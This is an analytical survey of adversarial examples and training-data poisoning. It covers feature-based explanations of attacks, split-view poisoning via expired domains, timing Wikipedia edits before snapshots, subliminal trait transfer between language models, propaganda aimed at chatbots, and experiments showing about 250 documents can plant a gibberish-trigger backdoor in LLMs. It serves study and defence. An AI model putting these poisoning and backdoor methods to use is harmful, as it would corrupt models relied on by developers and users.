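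The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on the shifted version, where dogs are labelled "frog", gave 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images their true labels, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned from visible shapes, it would have called the dogs in the test set frogs. A network trained with random targets reached 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 64.4% for shifted targets and 87.9% for random ones. The network trained on shifted targets had never seen a correctly labelled dog, but it had seen other animals with faint "dog" patterns added and the label "dog". It could learn to recognise real dogs from these images only if real dogs have those patterns too.

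### Objections to the thesis

The shifted version is better evidence than the random version, although its accuracy is lower, because robust features can leak into the random version. An attack that pushes an image towards "dog" may also make it look slightly more like a dog, and a network could learn from that. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten provably robust features. It got 23.5% of the test images right in the random version, so robust features account for some of that version's accuracy. In the shifted version it got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the robust features there point to the wrong label.

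*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can also learn to classify from unaltered images that are all mislabelled. This suggests that the second experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the result in *Discussion and Author Responses* and say it fits their account. A mediocre classifier might call a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, and a new network trained on this error learns a real association between green and frogs.

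*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) challenges a literal reading of the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Nakkiran altered images so that one network gave a chosen wrong label while ten similar networks still gave the right one. These images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A network trained on them with shifted labels classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% when the training images came from the standard attack. Such adversarial examples apparently contain no useful features and exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset with no brittle features, and a network trained on it still became fragile because it overfit to wrong labels.

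Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that these will remain after engineers have fixed every bug. This seems right. Whether an example exploits a useful feature or a quirk matters to an attacker mostly when preparing an attack on another model, since the examples that exploit quirks don't transfer.

It is less clear whether the brittle patterns are features at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the two kinds of filtered data using self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed on top of each network, compared with the same method trained on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the robust data kept at least 79% of the original performance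 under every method, while the non-robust data kept only 31% under the worst. The researchers conclude that the brittle patterns are shortcuts for supervised learning rather than real information about the objects. They also found that networks trained on the "robust" data did poorly under AutoAttack, the standard attack from the previous section. In one supervised test, accuracy under attack was only 12.37% when each pixel could change by up to 4/255.

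These results weaken the case for cleaning a model's data to make it robust. They matter less for explaining why supervised classifiers are vulnerable, because ordinary training will use a shortcut if it works on labelled photographs.

### Why robust classification needs more examples

If a network has to ignore the brittle features, each training image tells it less, so it should need more images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already proved something like this for a simple artificial problem. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers. A coin toss decides the label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and the example is then a random point around the centre of its class:

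$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star, \sigma^2 I)$$

The two centres, $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$, have length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate of each is about 1 in size. Each coordinate of an example also has independent noise of size $\sigma$, which Schmidt and colleagues allow to grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. In high dimensions any single coordinate is therefore mostly noise, but all $d$ coordinates together give a strong signal. A linear classifier that takes its weights from a single labelled example, $w = yx$, will with high probability get at least 99% of new examples right.

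A rough calculation shows why this classifier is fragile. When it scores a new example, the true parts of the weights contribute about $d$ in the right direction, and the noise in the weights mostly cancels out. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by $\epsilon$ can match each change to the sign of the weight, so the noise adds up instead of canceling. The attacker gains about $\epsilon\sigma$ per coordinate, or $\epsilon\sigma d$ in total, which eventually exceeds $d$ because $\sigma$ grows with dimension. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt{n}$, so the attacker's gain falls below $d$ once $n$ exceeds about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

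Each extra input dimension adds a weakly predictive feature, along with a noisy weight that an attacker can exploit. Only more training examples reduce the errors in these weights. The errors cancel across dimensions under ordinary conditions, but an attacker can change the input so that they all push the prediction in the same direction.

The theorem says that no cleverer method avoids this. For noise at the top of the allowed range and a fixed small $\epsilon$, the number of examples needed satisfies

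$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\leq\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\leq\; c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model, so a better architecture can't remove it. A 224 by 224 colour image contains 49 times as many numbers as a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, so the formula would ask for roughly seven times as many examples.

The formula assumes Gaussian data, which photographs are not, so it can't be used to calculate how many photographs a real product needs. Schmidt and colleagues also found a second artificial problem where the gap disappears. Every coordinate in that problem is either +1 or −1, so a classifier can remove any small change an attacker has made by first rounding its inputs to those values. They suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, whose digits are almost entirely black and white.

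The paper's experiments on real images support its theory. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all of its training images correctly even under attack, but its accuracy under attack on new images was only 47%. The corresponding gap on MNIST was small. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more data well before accuracy under attack did.

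### Adding unlabelled and generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, taken from a collection of 80 million tiny pictures and labelled by hand. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how to use the rest of the collection. The researchers searched it using a classifier with an extra class for "none of these" and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each of the ten classes. They added these 500,000 pictures to the training set, with labels from a model instead of a person, and then trained for robustness. The extra data helps a network that is already being trained to resist attacks. In ordinary training, the same pictures raised accuracy on unaltered images by 0.4 points but did not make the model robust.

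Suitable extra images run out quickly. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but increasing it to a million gave no further gain. Images lower in the ranking were less likely to show one of the ten classes.

Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures step by step, remove that limit because they can produce as many CIFAR-like images as computing power allows. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) replaced the images from an older generator with images from a newer one and left the rest of the training almost unchanged. People could not tell the two sets apart, yet robust accuracy rose, eventually to 70.69%. Evidently, people cannot see all the differences in image quality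 that matter to a classifier, which fits the earlier finding about brittle features.

### How far more data and computation can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much robustness CIFAR-10 models could gain from scale alone. They trained eight convolutional networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by FID, a score that is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. To these results they fitted a formula for the loss:

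$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term, $E'$, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on image quality, so poor images slow the gains from more data and limit the final result.

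Extra computation was best used to enlarge the model and the dataset at about the same rate when the images were good, but more of it should have gone to the model when the images were worst. Earlier teams had made their models too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million parameters and more data reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost a point better than an earlier 267-million-parameter network that reached 70.69% with the same training computation. The largest run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

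The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. To see why, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members classify the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under attack. Assuming people would get all the other images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The attack had changed some of the tiny, blurry pictures so much that they no longer clearly showed the original object, and some showed a different one. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 images as invalid for this reason. Excluding them raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

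The two estimates agree strikingly well, but neither is very firm. The human figure of 90% comes from only three researchers, and the attack targeted the network, so it doesn't measure how well people resist attacks aimed at them. The scaling estimate is a long extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, at least a hundred million times more than their best run used. I trust the exact ceiling less than the practical conclusion that nobody is going to close the gap by scaling up this method.

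Progress since then seems to have been slow. The 73.71% network tops the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, and even the disputed higher score in Bunzel's comparison is less than two points above it. Both scores cover only small pixel changes, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that shifting or rotating a picture can also fool state-of-the-art models.

### Shared training data and transfer

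If the target's training set is public, an attacker can train a surrogate on the same images. The surrogate will probably learn many of the same brittle features, so attacks that fool it may also fool the target. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five architectures on a dataset they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this dataset were also the ones that attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled most often.

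In Nakkiran's test with matched data, both networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Standard attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 made the first network give a chosen wrong label 99.6% of the time, and the second network gave the same wrong label 52.1% of the time. When the attacks instead limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2.5, five times the larger limit in the table above, the second network gave the chosen label 82.5% of the time. The share of images it mislabeled in any way must be at least as high. An attacker who has the public dataset and guesses the architecture may therefore need only a few attempts, without seeing the target's weights.

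But these figures come from networks that share both data and architecture, so we can't tell from them how much the shared data contributes. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), a study of how attacks transfer between models, sets out eight cases that help separate the two, in which the attacker and the victim have the same or different data sources, architectures and class balances. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies four of these cases to detectors of faked images, with class balance held equal. To measure the effect of the data, it is fairer to compare two attackers who both use the wrong architecture, one with the victim's dataset and one with another. Comparing the case where everything matches with the case where only the data differ would exaggerate the effect, because in the fully matched case the attacker also has the victim's weights.

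The target model's training method may matter as much as its training data. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three convolutional architectures all trained with labels, but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, even when the networks shared an architecture and dataset. An attacker who knows the dataset but not the training method could therefore choose a bad surrogate.

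Keeping the training data secret is probably a weak defence for a model that classifies common things, because similar datasets share much the same brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues point out that adversarial examples transfer even between models trained on independently collected samples, so an attacker who wants to fool a street-sign classifier can photograph street signs and train a model on them to build the attack. Secrecy should help more when outsiders can't collect similar data, such as scans from an unusual industrial sensor. Even then, it does nothing against someone who has the weights, and little against someone who can send enough queries to build an attack directly. If the dataset leaks, the owner has to collect new images and retrain, and new images of the same objects would probably contain much the same brittle features.

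## Where training data come from and who can alter them

An attacker who copies a training set can use it to build a better surrogate model, but to poison a model, the attacker must get altered data into the set before training starts. How hard this is depends on where the data come from. Anyone can publish a web page that a crawler might collect, but perhaps only a dozen people can change the labels on a hospital's scans.

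| Source | Who can write to it | What gets in the attacker's way |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Anyone with a website | The crawler has to find the page, and the developer's filters have to keep it |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone, usually for a short time | Volunteers undo bad edits, often within minutes |
| Code repositories | Anyone in their own project, maintainers in popular ones | Maintainers review contributions from outsiders |
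| User feedback | Any customer, or one person with many accounts | A single rating has little weight |
| Purchased annotation | The annotators and their employer | The buyer can have several people label the same item |
| Customers' fine-tuning files | The customer's staff and suppliers | The damage usually stays within that customer's model |
| Downloaded models | Whoever trained or uploaded the model | Users have to pick that model over others |
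| Model-generated text | Whoever controls the model that writes it | The developer can filter the text or choose another model |

People who can alter training data can often alter only part of each example. Someone who takes over a picture's web address can replace the picture but not the caption, which the dataset's maintainer has already copied. An annotator can change only the caption.

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes how developers build products from shared datasets, trained models and code libraries, to which thousands of people contribute. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own carefully checked files is still exposed to everything the original developer trained it on. Inspecting the published data may not help, because a supplier could train the model on malicious data and publish a clean dataset instead. In one demonstration Lohn cites, researchers planted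 a backdoor in a model that judged whether reviews were positive. The letter combinations "cf" and "bb" triggered the backdoor, which could survive further training on new data.

### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Maintainers publish this index because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage them from distributing hundreds of millions of images. The image at an address can change between indexing and download, and in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) exploit this with an attack they call split-view poisoning. The simplest version requires no hacking, because anyone can buy a domain name after its owner stops paying for it and then serve new images from the old addresses.

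"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. The study used two data centres to look up every domain in the datasets, in May and again in August 2022. It counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also selling it. It then calculated the share of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000 by first buying the domains that hosted the most pictures per dollar. The paper's table, which includes three newer datasets, gives lower limits of between 0.01% and 0.61%, while its main text gives 0.02% to 0.79%. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

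Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, expired domains hosted 6.48% of the pictures, compared with 0.29% in LAION-2B-en from 2022. New datasets are also exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000.

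An attacker who buys an expired domain can poison only the copies of a dataset that are downloaded afterward. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains and at least half of its requests there were for those pictures. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

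They also confirmed that an attacker can succeed by controlling only the pictures. They chose captions in LAION-400M whose pictures an attacker could have replaced for $1,000, replaced 1,000 of those pictures in a private copy of the dataset, and trained a model on that copy. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

This shows that the attack was feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone had used it. The researchers searched two of the datasets for domains with both a new owner and altered pictures, and the only match belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

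### Edits timed before a snapshot

An attacker can change a Wikipedia page immediately but usually can't keep it changed. However, developers train on complete copies of the site, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month at the time of the study. If a false edit is on a page when it is copied, the edit stays in that copy even if an editor removes it from the live site five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning.

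The attacker needs to know when the program will reach a particular article. Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, but the program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a similar speed each time. If $t_0$ is the start of the current copy and $t_i$ is the moment it reaches article $i$, then

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where "prev" marks the same times for the previous copy. For example, if the last copy started at midnight and reached the article at 14:00, and the new one starts at 01:00, the attacker should expect it at about 15:00. Wikipedia publishes the start times. It doesn't publish the time for each article, but the researchers could work that out from which edits had made it into the previous copy. Most of their predictions were within about half an hour of the time they later reconstructed.

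An edit can fail by coming too late, after the program has passed, or too early, so that an editor undoes it first. The researchers went through 18 months of edits to see how long reversals took, and about 32% took more than an hour. They then estimated the share of malicious edits that would succeed if the attacker made each one at the predicted time plus an adjustment $a$:

$$\mathcal{A}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \big(1 - p_{\text{rev},i}(a)\big)\, \mathbb{1}[\text{edit } i \text{ is in time}]$$

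Here $D$ is the set of articles, $p_{\text{rev},i}(a)$ is the chance that an editor undoes the edit before the program copies the article, and the last factor is 1 if the edit is made before then and 0 if not. The exact copying times were uncertain, so the calculation used the least favourable time for each factor. With the best value of $a$, the result was 6.5%.

An attacker who made one malicious edit to every article in the English Wikipedia would get at least 6.5% of those edits into the copy, if nobody blocked the account. For an attacker targeting a single article, 6.5% is the average chance of success per attempt, and the attacker can try again. The estimate may be too low for subtle edits, since the researchers timed only edits that editors had caught.

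Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 had Wikipedias that were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given page will be copied. Training sets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

### From Wikipedia to the whole training set

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, use the 6.5% to estimate how much of a language model's training data an attacker could reach. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open family of language models, so

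$$0.065 \times 0.043 \approx 0.0028$$

or about 0.28% of the whole training set. (They give it as 0.27%.) This is more than the 0.1% they used in their experiments, where three of four attacks survived the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. Carlini and colleagues counted documents, but Zhang and colleagues apply the figure to tokens, which is right only if the poisoned articles are of average length and the attacker replaces their entire text. If each edit changed a tenth of the article, the exposure would be 0.028%. The attacker also has to edit millions of articles within a day without hitting rate limits or being banned, which Carlini and colleagues consider unlikely. Finally, the developer has to use that copy, and the poisoned text has to get through the developer's filters.

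An attacker who makes fewer edits would poison much less of the data. If someone made 10,000 edits and 6.5% of them succeeded, 650 articles would be poisoned. Assuming Wikipedia has seven million articles of equal length, that is about 0.009% of Wikipedia and 0.0004% of the OLMo data. The simplest attack that Zhang and colleagues tried, which makes the model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger, clearly worked at poisoning rates of 0.001% and above. The headline figure is therefore better read as an upper limit for one copy of one source than as a forecast, although the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share.

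Other factors raise the estimate. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, and the same articles may appear again in a web crawl. The estimate also depends on the corpus. Wikipedia supplied only 1.5% of the Pile, a large text collection, but over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, so the same multiplication gives about 0.1% for the Pile and nearly 5% for BERT.

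### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, a way around the obvious precaution of reading that text, or filtering it with software, to remove anything objectionable.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning, although no training example mentioned an animal.

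A little algebra shows why a shared starting point matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base model and $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$ those of a teacher that has acquired a trait through a small change in its weights. For any input $x$, the teacher's output is approximately

$$f(\theta_0 + \Delta_T, x) \approx f(\theta_0, x) + J\Delta_T$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Now let the student start from the same $\theta_0$ and take one small gradient step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, and therefore

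$$\Delta_T^\top \Delta_S = \eta \,\| J\Delta_T \|^2 \geq 0$$

The student generally moves towards the teacher's change and never away from it, whatever $x$ is about. Imitating the teacher on number lists can therefore also shift the student's responses about cats. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's and the product can have either sign. The argument covers a single small step and doesn't establish how strongly the trait will show.

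Subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student models share a base model, but it can occur when they don't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small language models, in which the student learned from numbers written by a teacher biased toward a target animal. They compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the target animal than any control. Among these, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the two models shared their initial random weights but had seen their training data in a different order, 47% of students beat every control, typically by 6.0 points. When the initial weights also differed, 19% did, and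 the typical rise was 0.8 points.

Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random numbers that matched the teacher's frequencies. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. A reviewer who checked the lines one by one would find nothing wrong.

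This is still an unreliable method of attack. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt included the standard instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it (the untrained model was at 8.9%). Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

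A student model can pick up harmless traits from its teacher, such as a fondness for wolves, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors also passed from teacher to student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the teacher's bias can come from a prompt alone, so whoever writes the prompts for a data-generating model may have some ability to alter the models trained on its output. A developer should therefore record which model wrote each batch of text, what base model it came from and what instructions it had. Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's should weaken the transfer, but Tang and colleagues cite studies in which content with more meaning than numbers carried preferences between model families.

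### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI through its sources is the Pravda network, a group of automated websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. According to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, the chatbots repeated the claims in more than 33% of cases, and seven cited Pravda articles as sources.

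People seem to read very little of this material, which is one reason to think it is meant for machines. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an analysis of the network's German site by journalists at the German broadcaster NDR. The site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, and 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. But when the journalists put 30 queries to chatbots, the answers cited the network only twice.

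Neither result shows that the network has poisoned anyone's training data. Many chatbots search the web when they receive a question and add the pages they find to the model's input. This process, called retrieval, leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a chatbot cites a Pravda article, retrieval is the most likely explanation, and the operator can stop the citations the same day by blocking the site. If the model had learned the claim in training, blocking the site would make no difference, and the operator would have to retrain the model or correct it some other way.

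Researchers could separate the effects of training data from those of search by asking the same questions with search switched off, and by comparing models trained before and after the propaganda articles appeared. The published figures mostly mix the two effects or point to search. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the answers it counted. The questions concerned subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search would find mainly the propaganda, so the 70% figure reflects the worst conditions rather than ordinary use.

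The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian outlet, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% rebutted them. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" (from retrieval-augmented generation) for placing false material where search-based chatbots will find it. This is not poisoning in the sense used here, because it doesn't alter the training data.

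The American Sunlight Project, which proposed the idea of "LLM grooming", estimates in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that chatbots in the EU give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. It multiplied survey figures on who uses chatbots for news by the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches, the number of answers per visit and the share of answers with Russian influence. An error in any of these figures causes a proportional error in the total. Even an accurate total would measure only users' exposure to Russian influence, not how that influence got into the answers.

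There is good evidence that the Pravda network publishes at scale and that chatbots sometimes retrieve its pages, but not that its articles are in training sets. Some quite plausibly are, given how many there are and how widely developers crawl the web.

### Deliberate campaigns

Evidence of intent is stronger for a Russian programme called Project 2026. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a company under US, UK and EU sanctions. The plans included copies of Wikipedia, fake think tanks and reference sites designed for AI developers to scrape into their datasets. An operation aimed at Germany involved more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. If the documents are genuine, they show an intent to poison training data. They don't show that the plans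 worked, and the agency had an incentive to exaggerate because it had quotas to meet.

Lautman also describes a Ukrainian engineer who asked three chatbots for maps of Ukraine, and all three coloured Crimea as Russian. The engineer traced this partly to Natural Earth, a free map database that lists Russia as Crimea's sovereign. Lautman treats the entry as part of the Russian effort, though the entry alone isn't proof that anyone tampered with the database. Either way, one disputed record in a popular source can spread to many products.

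Some artists poison their own pictures to keep AI companies from training image generators on them. They can do this with Nightshade, free software that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024. It alters the pixels of a picture of a dog so that a person still sees a dog, but a model trained on the picture learns features of a cat. The caption remains correct, so this is a clean-label attack. After training on enough such pictures, a generator asked for a dog starts to produce something more like a cat.

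The artist needs only a website that a company's crawler visits. Nightshade worked on models in the team's own experiments, but this doesn't establish that it has damaged a commercial generator. A company can filter suspicious pictures or use older copies of its data, and it has little reason to announce that an attack has worked. Nightshade also makes the security policy debatable, since the artist changes only the artist's own files, and the company takes them without asking.

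### What provenance controls prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one bit. If a dataset's index includes the hash of every picture, the downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. This stops split-view poisoning if the maintainer computed the hashes before the attack, because a match proves only that the file has not changed since it was hashed.

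Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Hashes are now available for six: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. FaceScrub and PubFig (from version 1.2 on) already included hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

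Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data, because websites often resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Requiring a match would have discarded 62% of the available pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash.

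With a signed snapshot, the maintainer hashes a complete copy of the dataset and signs the result with a private key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key approved this exact version, but not that the data are accurate or that the holder is honest. A signed copy of Natural Earth would pass the signature check with its entry for Crimea intact. A malicious maintainer could also produce a valid signature. Lohn describes how the volunteer who maintained Event-Stream, a code library with two million downloads a week, grew tired of it and handed it over to another volunteer, who promptly added code to steal Bitcoin and could have validly signed that version.

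Provenance records contain only what the collector wrote down. They are mainly useful after a developer learns that a source may have been altered. If a domain changed hands in March, for example, good records show which files came from it after that date and which models were trained on them. Without such records, the developer may have to throw out the whole dataset. Records can't easily cover everything, and Lohn thinks it is virtually impossible to find out who has shaped all the components of a machine-learning system.

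Delayed ingestion protects against malicious edits that editors soon correct. Wikipedia could take its copy, wait a day and then apply the corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening this window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Alternatively, Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a single malicious edit would have roughly a 10% chance of still being there when its article was copied. With either method, an edit's survival shows only that nobody has corrected it yet, which is weak evidence that the edit is sound if nobody watches the page. The researchers told Wikimedia staff, who acknowledged the weakness.

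None of these defenses works well for the open web, because a crawl has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to undo malicious changes, and even a legitimate page can change completely overnight. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different sites. This makes an attack harder for someone with one domain, but would do little to stop the operators of a network with hundreds of sites.

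In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security that covers many of these controls. It recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes and signing each revision of a dataset, and it discusses split-view and frontrunning attacks. A company that follows it will be better able to show that nobody altered its data in storage or in transit, but it still has to decide which sources to trust. Companies that download a finished model can't check its training data this way. The guidance suggests they get assurances from the developer, who may know little more than they do about the millions of websites in the crawl.

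## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

An attacker with a few hundred web pages controls a negligible share of a web crawl. Whether this protects the model depends on whether an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of samples. If it needs a fixed percentage, every extra clean page the developer collects dilutes the poison, so larger training sets are safer. If it needs a fixed number, extra clean pages don't help, and a larger crawl gives the attacker more places to put the samples.

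The two hypotheses' predictions diverge quickly as models grow, because developers train larger models on more data. A common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The table compares an attack that needs to poison 0.1% of all training tokens with one that needs 250 poisoned documents, assuming 1,680 tokens per document.

| Training set | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
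|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

From the first row to the last, the attacker's work grows 1,250-fold under the percentage hypothesis and not at all under the other.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

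The team planted the same gibberish backdoor as Zhang and colleagues, an attack often called denial-of-service. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

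where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned share of the largest training set was

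$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^9} = \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, once they had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

Because the team tried only three document counts, the threshold could still rise slowly with the size of the dataset. A rough bound is possible. Suppose the number needed grows as $D^a$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, so that $a = 1$ is the percentage hypothesis and $a = 0$ is a constant number. The 600-million-parameter model needed more than 100 documents for 12 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model needed at most 250 for 260 billion. Therefore

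$$a < \frac{\ln(250/100)}{\ln(260/12)} \approx 0.3$$

This rules out the percentage hypothesis for this attack in this range. If the same trend continued to 15 trillion tokens, the attacker would need at most about 840 documents.

Another weakness of the main comparison is that model size and dataset size grew together. If larger models need fewer examples to learn, this could hide some dilution by the extra clean data. The runs with half and double the data varied the amount of data alone and gave similar results, but they cover only a fourfold range.

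### Changing the mixture and the order

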